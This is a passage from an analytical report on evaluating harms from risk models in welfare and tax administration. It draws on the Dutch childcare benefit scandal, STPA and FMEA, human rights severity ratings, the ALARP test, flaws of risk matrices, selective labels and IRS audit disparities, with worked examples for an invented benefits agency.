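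In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe applied STPA to the tax administration's work in those years. They found a lack of coordination around its central database of "signals", or recorded suspicions. Several divisions could add and change signals, each by its own procedure, and a caseworker could not tell who had entered, altered or acted on a signal. The divisions' procedures diverged, and data quality fell. *Controlling the Point of Emergence* (Enbergs, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, adds that the database held signals about large companies as well as individuals.

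The tax administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once a person was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker for a personal check. Until 2019, staff also used data from the list to train and test those models. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

Such a loop can make one family look far riskier than another that behaves identically. Suppose two families each make a mistake in one year out of ten. The tax administration checks the first every year because it is on the list, while the second has a 5% chance of being checked each year. Over 4.8 years, the administration can expect to find 0.48 mistakes in the first family and 0.024 in the second, so the first looks 20 times as risky. A model trained on those records would learn to flag families like the first, and its predictions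 would look accurate when staff tested it on data from the same list.

The remaining fault concerned a mark called "1x1", which Enbergs explains meant that staff should check a person's further requests individually. The debt collection department took it to mean proven fraud. It refused personal payment plans to people with the mark and demanded the whole sum, without the relief that other debtors could get after 24 months. The debt collectors had no direct access to the database and worked from lists that other staff sent them. They also had no appeal process for people they regarded as fraudsters. A test of the model's accuracy would not have found this fault, because the caseworkers applied the mark as intended, the computers passed it on correctly, and the collectors followed the rule for fraudsters.

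*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* is a two-page retrospective study by Enbergs and colleagues. It takes its facts about the list and the mark from a 2021 audit by the accountants PwC, so it shows that STPA can describe the failures clearly, but not that STPA would have predicted them. STPA might well have caught the "1x1" mark. An analyst in 2014 who wondered why a collector would refuse a payment plan to an honest parent would have had to ask the collectors what the mark meant to them, which would not have taken long. The feedback loop would have been harder to spot, though an entry for "mark lasts too long" could have led the analyst towards it.

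The choice of boundary matters more. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts of a system that its designers have some control over, so Enbergs treated government policy as a given. Yet his history of the scandal describes members of parliament demanding tougher action on benefit fraud after an earlier case, and the Council of State, one of the country's highest courts, allowing the tax administration to reclaim the entire benefit when the amount paid was wrong. An analysis with that boundary can recommend better marks and lists, but it leaves out the rule that ruined people. A single agency's diagram also leaves out how changes in one benefit affect others. Pel (2022) studied these spillovers between Dutch benefits and traced the problem mainly to laws written separately for each organisation, with nobody in charge of the whole.

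### What officials mention, and what they leave out

Officials might already think this way without knowing the vocabulary. Delfos and colleagues interviewed twelve professionals at ten Dutch public organisations, some of whom worked with machine learning and some of whom supervised its use. The interviewees talked readily about unclear responsibilities, fear of blame and colleagues who did not understand the software. One interview covered a citizen who kept suffering wrong decisions until the organisations involved met. They found that the organisation receiving the data interpreted it differently from the one that had sent it, much as the debt collectors had misread "1x1".

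Four ideas from system safety were missing from their accounts:

- Nobody spelled out which accidents a system must prevent, or set constraints like the rule that a train cannot move with a door open.
- Interviewees knew that institutions cause harm, but did not build that knowledge into the design. They treated biased data, for instance, as something to correct inside the model.
- They wanted clear responsibilities, but did not describe a structure running from lawmakers down to caseworkers in which each level sets limits on the one below.
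- They did not mention that systems tend to become more dangerous over time, as pressure for savings grows and people forget why a safeguard exists.

Delfos and colleagues asked broadly about risks and how to reduce them, so an interviewee who never mentioned drift might have agreed that it was a risk if asked about it. The sample is also small and entirely Dutch. Still, an agency holding an open discussion about risk should probably not expect these four subjects to come up unprompted, and STPA prompts discussion of at least the first and third.

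### Politics and arbitrary power

Engineers mostly agree on what a plane crash is, but people disagree about whether a benefits agency does more wrong by missing a fraud or by investigating an honest claimant. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, therefore began with an actor analysis, which maps the organisations involved, what they want, how they see the problem and what power they have. They then applied STPA to Dutch social security. They did this work while the Netherlands was setting up a national algorithm watchdog.

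The actor analysis showed that the watchdog had no formal powers at the time and that interest groups had little power. It also identified "double binds", in which agencies have to treat people individually but also equally, and help claimants while policing them. The balance between these demands shifts with politics. Efficiency and toughness on fraud dominated in the early 2010s, care for citizens became more important after the scandal, and efficiency has recently regained priority along with enthusiasm for AI. This history helps to explain why managers set the targets they do, but an ordinary control diagram would leave it out.

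The wider view made the safety analysis vaguer. Segeren and colleagues identified three hazards: flawed logic in an algorithm, flawed information in an algorithm, and citizens who misunderstand the role of algorithms. By the standards of the *STPA Handbook*, the first two look more like causes inside a component than states of the whole system. The researchers left specific constraints out of scope and said the study's breadth made them hard to write. They also acknowledged that deciding what to include in such a large diagram involves the analyst's own judgement. An agency would do better to use the actor analysis to choose its boundary and losses, and then draw a much smaller diagram.

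Nouws and Dobbe (2024), in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, extend the idea of a hazard to arbitrary power. They draw four forms of it from legal theory: officials or designers acting on their own will, people having no means to contest a decision, rules that nobody can predict or understand, and decisions that are unfair in the particular case. On this view, the opportunity for arbitrary conduct is a hazard even before anyone has suffered from it. An agency could then object to a hold that people cannot appeal without proving how much distress it causes.

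The example is DUO, the Dutch agency for student grants. Until 2015, students who lived with their parents received a smaller grant. An algorithm picked out students who might be lying about their address, five officials narrowed the selection, and outside firms visited the students' homes. Lawyers noticed that a high number of the accused had a migration background, and courts overturned most of those accusations. Each ruling corrected one decision but left the selection method unchanged. In STPA's terms, the rulings were feedback that never reached anyone who could change the algorithm. DUO had not tested its system for bias, and the pattern became public only in 2023.

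Nouws and Dobbe take their order of remedies from safety engineering: eliminate the hazard if possible, otherwise make it less likely, and limit the damage if it still happens. They prefer passive controls, which work without anyone acting. The agency could eliminate H1, at least where a hold causes it, by paying claimants during the review, with some risk of losing money to fraud. It could make H1 less likely by having holds expire automatically after 14 days, which is safer than relying on a manager to lift them. Emergency payments only limit the damage. An expiry date on the Dutch monitoring list would also have been an inexpensive passive control.

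### Failure analysis and lists of harms

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older and more familiar method, engineers divide a system into components, ask how each could fail and with what effect, and often estimate how likely each failure is. For the agency, they would list the model, the payment software, the letters and the telephone line. They might discover that one server failure could freeze 20,000 payments, or that letters go to old addresses. A team using FMEA would probably find these dangers faster than one drawing control diagrams, but it would likely miss the "1x1" mark, because no component failed.

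Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, draw a related distinction, associating FMEA with events that are unreliable but not unsafe and STPA with events that are unsafe but not unreliable. If the agency's model crashes and every claim goes through unchecked, the model is unreliable but no claimant goes hungry. Claimants do go hungry if the model runs without a fault but holds more claims than reviewers can clear.

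Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, with much less time and money. They are promoting their own method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of giving detailed results, so an agency shouldn't base its budget on this claim. Their objection to failure probabilities is more convincing. Calculating a failure probability assumes that failures occur at random, as when metal wears out, but software and people don't behave that way.

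A harm taxonomy lists the kinds of harm that technology has caused or could cause. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy has five categories: allocative harms such as a refused loan, representational harms such as stereotyping, poorer service for some groups, harms between people, and harms to society. A team can go through such a list in an afternoon, and it may help engineers think of losses they would otherwise miss, but it doesn't show how their own system would produce those losses.

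Measures built around categories tend to have the same weakness. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers and matched them to hazards and to the five categories. About 57% assessed the model, 43% its output, and 25% how people interact with the output (some measures counted more than once). Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust accounted for about 90% of the measures, leaving very few for dignity, the principle closest to humiliation. Researchers typically considered only a narrow set of hazards for each type of harm. An agency that took its checks from this literature would scrutinise its model but hardly look at how its debt collectors behave. Some of the officials Delfos and colleagues interviewed had a more basic worry, that checklists make "people stop thinking", as one supervisor put it.

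| | STPA | FMEA | Harm taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Losses, and who controls what | A list of components | Categories of harm |
| Good for finding | Misread marks, missing feedback, loops | Breakdowns and their effects | Kinds of loss the team had overlooked |
| Likely to miss | Anything outside the diagram | Harm with every component working | How the harm comes about |
| Main cost | Training, and interviews across departments | Detailed work on each component | A few hours, and false reassurance |

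The methods combine well. An agency could use a taxonomy to extend its list of losses, STPA to work out how they might happen, and FMEA for the few components that people depend on in an emergency, such as the payment desk. STPA may also become less work. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) turned it into a guideline for AI systems, using three case studies and a trial with graduate students. The trial suggests that beginners can learn the method, but the students didn't have to get another department to share its procedures, as an agency might.

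### Who takes part

Leveson and Thomas leave it to stakeholders to name the losses, and add that management, regulators or customers may define them. Claimants lack the power of a manufacturer's customers to refuse to buy, so unless the agency invites claimants to take part, managers will decide what counts as a loss to them. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, argues that digital welfare must draw on the lived experience of the people it serves and remain open to challenge. This has practical as well as democratic value, because someone who has been through a review knows what it is like to explain a missed rent payment to a landlord, and may know why friends stopped reporting their earnings.

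Even the Delft research did little of this. Delfos and colleagues interviewed professionals, and Segeren and colleagues relied on documents and expert interviews. Segeren and colleagues do recommend involving citizens, and they found that the Dutch agencies already consult citizen panels or other representatives. A panel is useful for naming losses and testing scenarios, but it is no substitute for control. Some officials in the Delfos study described citizens as a check on government systems. The researchers call that unrealistic at present, because citizens cannot see the risks, don't know how the systems work and have few ways to intervene.

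Frontline staff also need to take part and to feel free to talk. In TU Delft's *A safe and just algorithm*, Dobbe describes a culture of fear and blame at the Dutch tax administration that added to the distress of the scandal's victims. A debt collector who expects punishment for misreading a mark will not volunteer what he thinks it means. Claimants have more to lose, particularly during a fraud check, so an agency might recruit former claimants through an advice charity and pay them for their time.

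### Knowing when to stop

Nobody can show that such an analysis is complete. If the agency's diagram has 12 control actions, the four questions produce 48 cells, and a reviewer can check that each one has an entry or a reason for being empty. The reviewer can then confirm that the analysts covered the diagram, but not that they drew every controller or imagined every context. A diagram of the Dutch benefits office alone could have had all its cells filled in and still have left out the debt collectors. Delfos and colleagues accept that people cannot foresee every state of a complex system.

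FMEA and taxonomies have the same limit, so the objection is no reason for an agency to prefer them. It is a reason to write down what the analysis left out, as Leveson and Thomas advise for excluded losses, and to repeat the analysis when managers raise the number of holds or another department starts using the data. The agency also needs a rule for when to stop. Delfos and colleagues ended their interviews when the last few added little that was new, and an agency could stop when new participants no longer add hazards. This rule works only if the participants differ from one another, because a group made up only of managers might run out of new hazards before anyone has spoken to a claimant.

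## Judging harms that have no known probability

A hazard analysis gives an agency a list of what could go wrong, but not the order in which to deal with it. Analysts usually rank risks by multiplying the likelihood of each harm by its severity. The invented benefits agency cannot do this for humiliation or eviction, but its officials must still decide which hazards to remove and which to accept. Engineers who write safety-critical software have long had a similar problem.

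### Integrity levels

A programmer's mistake is in the software from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same inputs trigger it, so software failures aren't random. Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that safety standards for machinery apply numerical failure targets only to random hardware faults and treat all software faults as systematic.

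Engineers assign software a safety integrity level instead of estimating how often it will fail. They rate the consequences of a malfunction, along with a few related factors, and look up the level in a table. Another table lists the design, testing and review techniques that developers must use at that level. Worse consequences require more rigorous development.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes the version for cars. Engineers score how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often drivers are in situations where it would matter, and how well a driver could keep control, then add the scores to get the level. Dropping from the highest level to the next can halve the development effort, so borderline scores matter a great deal. They are also easy to argue about. For example, one frequency score covers situations that arise a few times a year and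 the next covers those that arise once a month or more, so engineers must decide where six times a year belongs.

The agency could copy the idea by giving its highest level to software that holds payments and its lowest to software that sorts change-of-address forms. ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, considered extending the tables to machine learning and recommended assurance cases instead. Adler and Klaes, who took part, give several reasons, mostly drawn from factory robots:

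- The standards do not state how effective the listed techniques must be, so nobody can tell which new techniques for machine learning would be equally good.
- At the highest level, a safety function may fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 uses. Common classification models are wrong between once in ten and once in a thousand.
- The tables suit simple functions, such as a light barrier that stops a machine. A robot that steers around people depends on many assumptions about its surroundings, and engineers struggle to list them all.
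- A robot can behave exactly as specified and still be dangerous in a situation that nobody foresaw.

If each of the agency's million claims counted as one use, the weaker end of that target would allow 100 false alarms a year, but the model produces 15,000.

An auditor can check that developers used every technique on the list, but why those techniques should make the product safe remains implicit. In an assurance case, the developers have to write down that reasoning, so others can challenge it. Adler and Klaes also want developers to begin by showing that ordinary software could hardly do the job. The agency would then have to explain why a few written rules could not select claims about as well as its model, a question many public bodies probably skip.

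ExamAI put the proposal to a workshop of people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, and the discussion raised serious doubts. Two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same case. Checklists are often quicker and cheaper, and very few people know both safety engineering and data science. A benefits agency may employ nobody who knows either. It could still use levels more modestly, to decide how much evidence a case needs and how hard independent reviewers should try to defeat it.

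### Scale, scope and reversibility

Even a modest system of levels requires someone to judge severity, which engineers mostly define in terms of injury. Human rights practitioners define it more broadly. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and whether it can be reversed. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) applies the same idea to AI. It is voluntary guidance on assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is separate from the fundamental rights impact assessments in EU law.

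Scale is how serious the harm is to those who suffer it. Scope is how many people it affects and for how long. Reversibility is how far those people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. Assessors consider probability separately, so they can describe severity fully without it. The table applies the three terms to the invented agency, assuming that reviewers wrongly mark 300 people a year as suspected fraudsters.

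| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | Mild for someone with savings, grave for someone without | 15,000 people a year, for up to 13 days | High, if the money arrives before the claimant misses the rent |
| Wrongful fraud label | Serious, since other offices may refuse help | 300 people a year, for as long as the mark stays | Moderate, if the agency can find and correct every copy |
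| Eviction | Grave, especially for children and people who are ill | Unknown, perhaps anywhere from one or two to 150 people a year | Low, since paying off the arrears does not bring back the home |

The first row shows why an average rating would mislead. HUDERIA suggests asking which groups would suffer a harm most acutely and what proportion of each group it affects. Suppose the agency has 40,000 self-employed claimants, and 4,000 of them suffer a false alarm. That is one in ten, compared with about one in 90 of everyone else, a difference that the overall figure of 1.5% doesn't show.

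The Council of Europe lets authorities decide whether and how to combine the ratings. The agency would probably do better to keep them separate, because reversibility affects when it has to act. A late payment is almost fully reversible on the second day of a hold. A month later it may have led to rent arrears, and later still to an eviction. Paying people sooner therefore reduces both the mildest and the worst harms in the table, and the agency can see this without knowing how many evictions its holds cause.

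Under HUDERIA, an agency should first try to avoid a harm, then reduce it, then restore the affected person's position, and only then offer compensation. The first two steps are much the same as the safety engineers'. For evictions, the agency could avoid some of the harm by continuing to pay rent to landlords during a hold. For wrongful labels, it could send a correction to every office that received the label. Compensating someone after they have lost their home would be a poor substitute for either measure.

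### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has a test for how much an agency should spend on reducing a risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces a duty on employers to reduce risks to "as low as is reasonably practicable". The main authority is Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), which concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. Under the Court of Appeal's test, a mine owner could leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice it required, "in money, time or trouble", was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

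A precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth is therefore still compulsory. HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate. Its nuclear inspectors took as a starting point that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. IMechE's *How engineering firms balance safety measures and cost* quotes an HSE illustration in which spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that would kill 150 people is not.

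HSE's inspectors usually don't need such calculations, because they compare what an employer does with established good practice. The agency could do the same. If similar agencies end every hold automatically after 14 days, officials should have to explain why their agency does not.

Where there is no good practice to follow, officials can sometimes use the scales without putting a price on the harm in advance. One example is the automatic £200 payment the agency considered after its telephone survey. At worst, the agency would lose the £1 million that went to people whose claims contained errors. If the payment spared all of the roughly 1,200 people a year who go without food or heating for fear of asking, it would cost at most about £830 per person. With a factor of ten, officials could reject the payment only if they valued sparing someone that experience at less than £83. With a factor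 of two, the figure would be about £420.

HSE expects employers to test such results by varying the uncertain inputs, particularly when arguing that a precaution is not worth taking. The agency spoke to only 200 people, and the true number in need might be as low as 700. The cost would then be about £1,430 per person in need, or £143 at a factor of ten. Officials may still disagree about whether that is too much, but they can argue about it without a probability. HSE does not accept such a calculation as the whole case for leaving out a precaution.

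### When the state pays and the claimant suffers

Parliament wrote this duty for workplaces, so a benefits agency would be adopting it as a matter of policy. Some of the reasoning behind the duty applies less well to the agency. A mine owner profits from the mine, creates the danger and pays for the roof supports. At the agency, the savings go to the taxpayer, and the claimants who bear the risk have no say in the budget.

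HSE ignores whether an employer can afford a precaution, so that all employers face the same standard. An agency with a fixed budget might reasonably object that paying for a weekend payment desk would mean cutting something else, perhaps the telephone line that claimants use to ask about a hold. HSE's approach to transferred risk partly answers this objection. If a precaution moves the same hazard on to other people, the employer subtracts their added risk from the benefit. Under that approach, the agency could count the harm done by a slower telephone line against the desk, but it could not reject the desk simply by saying it lacked the money.

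The agency would also be weighing its own savings against other people's hunger. Software risk assessments have a poor record of accounting for harm to others. According to Tan and colleagues, one established list contains 12 kinds of risk, of which only one concerns the software's effect on users, society or the environment. Another contains 64, of which two concern users. A risk register based on such lists might include damage to the agency's reputation but omit people going hungry.

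A loss of trust is harder to weigh. HSE recognises a loss of public confidence in the arrangements for protecting people as a harm in itself, and takes it into account when it proposes regulations. The courts have not said whether employers must do the same.

### Rights that may not be traded

Under a gross disproportion test, a large enough saving can justify almost any harm, which human rights law does not always allow. The Council of Europe recommends considering early both whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks and whether its use is incompatible with human rights. If it is incompatible, the authority does not deploy it, however much money it would save.

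Many of the rights at stake can be weighed to some extent against other interests. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, allows proportionate interference with private life but bans inhuman or degrading treatment outright. The agency may therefore inspect bank statements, within limits, to prevent fraud, but it could not justify degrading treatment on the grounds that it saves money.

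Absolute rights are awkward to apply in advance when the harm is uncertain. If any chance of leaving someone destitute breached such a right, the agency could never hold a payment, and a paper-based system would be just as unlawful. But if only known cases counted, an agency could avoid a breach by not finding out. As a workable middle course, the agency could commit to releasing the money as soon as anyone learns that a claimant cannot buy food, and to looking for claimants who have not said so. Both duties would apply regardless of how many cases it expected, and it could not meet them by budgeting for compensation.

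### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid these arguments by using a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each square has a colour or priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order.

Krisper uses an example from Cox to compare two fuel leaks under a United States military standard. The first leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The first is rated a medium risk because an ounce counts as negligible, while the second is rated a high risk because ten pounds counts as marginal or even critical. But the first leak loses 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much fuel as the leak given higher priority.

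Officials often number the ratings and multiply them, but the numbers only show order, like places in a race, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Suppose the agency rates eviction as very high in severity and very low in likelihood, and a late payment as low in severity and medium in likelihood. If the five ratings run from 1 to 5, eviction scores 5 and the late payment scores 6. If they run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, eviction scores 16 and the late payment scores 8. Krisper lists both ways of numbering, and the agency's top priority would depend on which one it chose.

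The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains another of Cox's results, that ranking risks at random can be better than using a matrix if severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common. A matrix can rank a risk with an extreme rating for either likelihood or severity above a larger risk that is middling on both. The agency's more severe harms also tend to be rarer, with thousands of late payments and probably far fewer evictions.

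Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices, arguing that they give some consistency, keep a workshop on track and promote discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. He also objects that critics study badly defined matrices without considering the information people put into them. Primatech, a process safety firm, says that careful design can avoid reversals in the ranking. Cox himself accepted that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together.

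The defence is strongest where someone can check the result. Anyone can see that the matrix misranked the fuel leaks, because both are measured in pounds of fuel. Humiliation and eviction have no common unit, so nobody could prove whether a matrix had ranked them correctly. Krisper's preferred alternative, full quantification with ranges, might work for evictions but not for humiliation. The agency could reasonably use a matrix to start a meeting, as long as officials record their reasons for each rating and don't base the decision on the colour of a square alone.

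### Who sets the limit

Somebody has to decide what counts as "gross", "timely" or "intolerable". Britain is now arguing about how to make such judgements in nuclear power. HSE divides risks into those that are unacceptable whatever the benefit, those that are tolerable if they are as low as reasonably practicable, and those that are broadly acceptable. For a member of the public, it sets the boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable at a one in a million chance of death per year. The nuclear regulator assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of fatal cancer, which gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

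The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argues that regulators keep tightening such targets even when the benefit is negligible. It says the government should set the national standard instead, partly because regulators cannot take account of wider benefits such as cleaner air. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised an expert panel on the terms and a definition of "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that some of the work on defining risk was more than 90 days late by late September.

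The complaint about the ratchet is plausible, since people blame a nuclear regulator for an accident more readily than for an expensive power station. A benefits agency probably faces the opposite pressure, because newspapers and ministers notice fraud, while few people notice a claimant who goes hungry during a review. Officials there who set their own limits are therefore likely to allow more holds over time. DWP is responsible for both kinds of official, as it is also the nuclear regulator's parent department.

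Legislators have a better claim to decide how much hardship is acceptable in return for savings, but they face the same pressure, as the Dutch parliament did before the childcare benefit scandal. Courts are more independent, and HSE accepts that they ultimately decide whether an employer has complied. But courts can rule only when someone brings a case, usually after the harm has occurred, and they have said little about what "reasonably practicable" means.

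Even the gross disproportion test is disputed. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 judgment from Britain's highest court that called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Nail's law firm proposed plain proportionality instead, and the Taskforce adopted almost the same wording. The change would matter to claimants if benefits agencies borrowed the new test. If proportionate meant only that benefits must match costs, the agency could reject the £200 payment by valuing a person's hunger at anything under £830. With a gross disproportion factor of ten, it would have to value that hunger at under £83.

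Affected people could also set limits. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance*, on digital mental health services, includes a template argument in which stakeholders judge whether developers have dealt with enough sources of bias to meet their concerns. HUDERIA recommends including the views of those most at risk, but leaves the form of consultation to the authorities. An agency may well hesitate to let claimants decide whether it checks their claims, since taxpayers and other claimants also have an interest, but it has much less reason to set the definitions alone. For instance, Parliament could fix the longest permissible hold, while a panel of former claimants decides whether help within 48 hours is soon enough for a household with no food.

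## Evidence when most outcomes are never observed

The agency needs to know whether it is keeping within the limits set for it, but its records cover only some of the people it deals with. The invented agency knows of 5,000 errors among the 20,000 claims it held, and nothing about the 980,000 it paid unchecked. The overall error rate is 0.5% if none of the unchecked claims contained an error, and 98.5% if all of them did. The records can't rule out the higher figure, though no official would believe it. Narrowing the range requires either making an assumption about the unchecked claims or checking more of them.

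### Claims that nobody checked

The standard example of selective labels is bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains that a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, and that judges don't release people at random. Judges may also respond to things no file records, such as a defendant's behavior in the courtroom. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child protection, where some outcomes, such as a child's placement in foster care, are observed only if officials first decide to investigate the family. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive, especially where earlier decisions screened people in or out.

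A benefits agency doesn't find out whether a claim was correct if it pays the claim without review, so outcomes are missing for lenient decisions, whereas in bail they are missing for strict ones. A model retrained on reviewed claims therefore has examples only of the kinds of claim that the old model held for review. If the old model never held a carer's claim, the new one has no examples of carers' errors, and testing it on reviewed claims won't reveal the gap.

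Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to underrepresented kinds of case, but this doesn't help when a group, such as carers, is missing from the sample entirely. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain every relevant fact. It suggests filling in some of the missing outcomes by using cases on which experts consistently make the same decision. An agency that did this would be treating its staff's shared habits as the truth, so it would need an independent reason to trust them.

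### Wrong labels and wrong targets

Even a reviewed claim can have the wrong label. The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducts most of its tax audits (each a check of one person's return) by post. If the taxpayer doesn't reply by the deadline, the IRS generally disallows the item in question, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

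Suppose the invented agency does the same, and 1,500 of its 5,000 "errors" are claimants who never answered. Some were claiming money they weren't due, while others had moved house, were in hospital or couldn't understand the letter. The held claims could then include anywhere from 3,500 to 5,000 real errors, and from 15,000 to 16,500 false alarms. A model trained on these labels would partly learn to predict who doesn't answer letters, and it would look accurate because the test data would contain the same mistake. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that collecting more data does not remove this kind of bias. The agency could instead record "no reply" as a separate outcome and send someone to visit a sample of these claimants.

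A model's labels can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. This can happen when an organisation uses a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for what it wants to know. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It predicted each patient's future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, report that using a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the model predicted costs competently, testing those predictions would have revealed little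 wrong.

The agency's own target, whether a reviewer finds an error, is also a proxy. It counts a £3 slip the same as a £3,000 fraud, and it depends on how hard reviewers look. To test a proxy, researchers need records from outside the institution. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff screen reports of child maltreatment. Researchers compared the tool's risk scores with injuries recorded by a children's hospital. A benefits agency could similarly check its view of which holds did no damage against landlords' records of rent arrears.

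### Checking claims at random

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to check some claims that the model did not select. Suppose the agency picks 2,000 of the 980,000 unheld claims at random and finds errors in 40, or 2%. That rate implies about 19,600 missed errors among all the unheld claims. The standard error of the rate is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000, or about 0.31 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side, from 1.4% to 2.6%, or between about 13,600 and 25,600 missed errors.

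The model therefore catches about 5,000 of 24,600 errors, or 20%, with a plausible range of 16% to 27%. The overall error rate is about 2.5%. Checking one in 490 unheld claims narrowed the range for that rate from 0.5–98.5% to roughly 1.9–3.1%.

Only one unheld claim in 50 contains an error, compared with one held claim in four, so the figure of 19,600 alone does not justify holding more claims. Holding more claims at random would cause 49 false alarms for every error found. Holding the next claims in the model's ranking would presumably find errors at a higher rate than that, though at a lower rate than the present holds. The agency could estimate this rate by drawing part of its sample from just below the model's cut-off.

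The calculation depends on how the agency runs the checks. Reviewers should not know which claims came from the model, as at DWP, because they may examine those more closely. Missing replies matter even more. If the agency confirms 40 errors but never hears from another 100 people in the sample, the sample could contain from 40 to 140 errors, and the estimate of missed errors would range from 19,600 to 68,600 before allowing for chance. A smaller sample with nearly complete replies would be more useful.

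### Random audits of American taxpayers

Besides its ordinary audits, the IRS already selects a large random sample of returns each year and checks them almost line by line to estimate how accurate returns are. Elzayn and colleagues used these random audits to study why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers.

The researchers first had to show that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at a higher rate than others, although it holds no data on race. They took about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary audits, and estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method splits each taxpayer between the two groups according to that probability. The other fits a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability. Under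 certain conditions, the first understates the gap and the second overstates it, so the true figure lies between them. The researchers tested these conditions on about 2.5 million records matched to North Carolina's voter register, which includes the race that voters report.

Researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. According to SIEPR's *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, a single Black man with dependants who claimed the credit was nearly 20 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant filing jointly with a spouse.

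Ordinary audits could not explain the gap, because they reveal underreported tax only on the returns the IRS chose to examine. The researchers turned to 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They treated the EITC returns among them as a small population in which they knew the underreported tax on every return, and worked out whom the IRS would have audited under different selection rules. The table gives the results for an overall audit rate of 1.45%, using the first of the two methods for estimating the gap.

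| Basis for selecting EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A model that predicts overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the real gap, while one that predicts all underreported tax reverses it. Black claimants more often overclaimed credits because of mistakes about which children they could claim for. The largest amounts of underreported tax came from people who had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and those people were disproportionately not Black. Prediction also contributed to the gap, which is wider for predicted overclaiming than for true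 overclaiming.

A shortage of trained examiners is a better defence of the IRS's choice of target than the cost of each audit. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income needs more experienced staff and costs $369.70 on average, against $23.09 for other EITC returns. But the returns chosen for predicted total underreporting had an average of $10,164 in underreported tax, compared with $5,952 for those chosen for predicted overclaiming. That difference is far larger than the extra cost of the audit, even if the IRS failed to collect much of it.

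The study is limited because the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the researchers had to simulate them, and because even a line-by-line audit can miss hidden income. But according to CSSP, the IRS commissioner confirmed the main finding about audit rates within months and promised changes.

### The cost and ethics of random checks

Only about 2% of the returns the IRS audited for 2014 were chosen at random. For the invented agency, 2% of its present workload would be 400 checks a year. If eight of those found errors, the agency would estimate that it had missed between about 8,500 and 38,000 errors. It could pool five years of results into a sample of 2,000, as Elzayn and colleagues did with audits, but the model and the benefit rules may change in that time.

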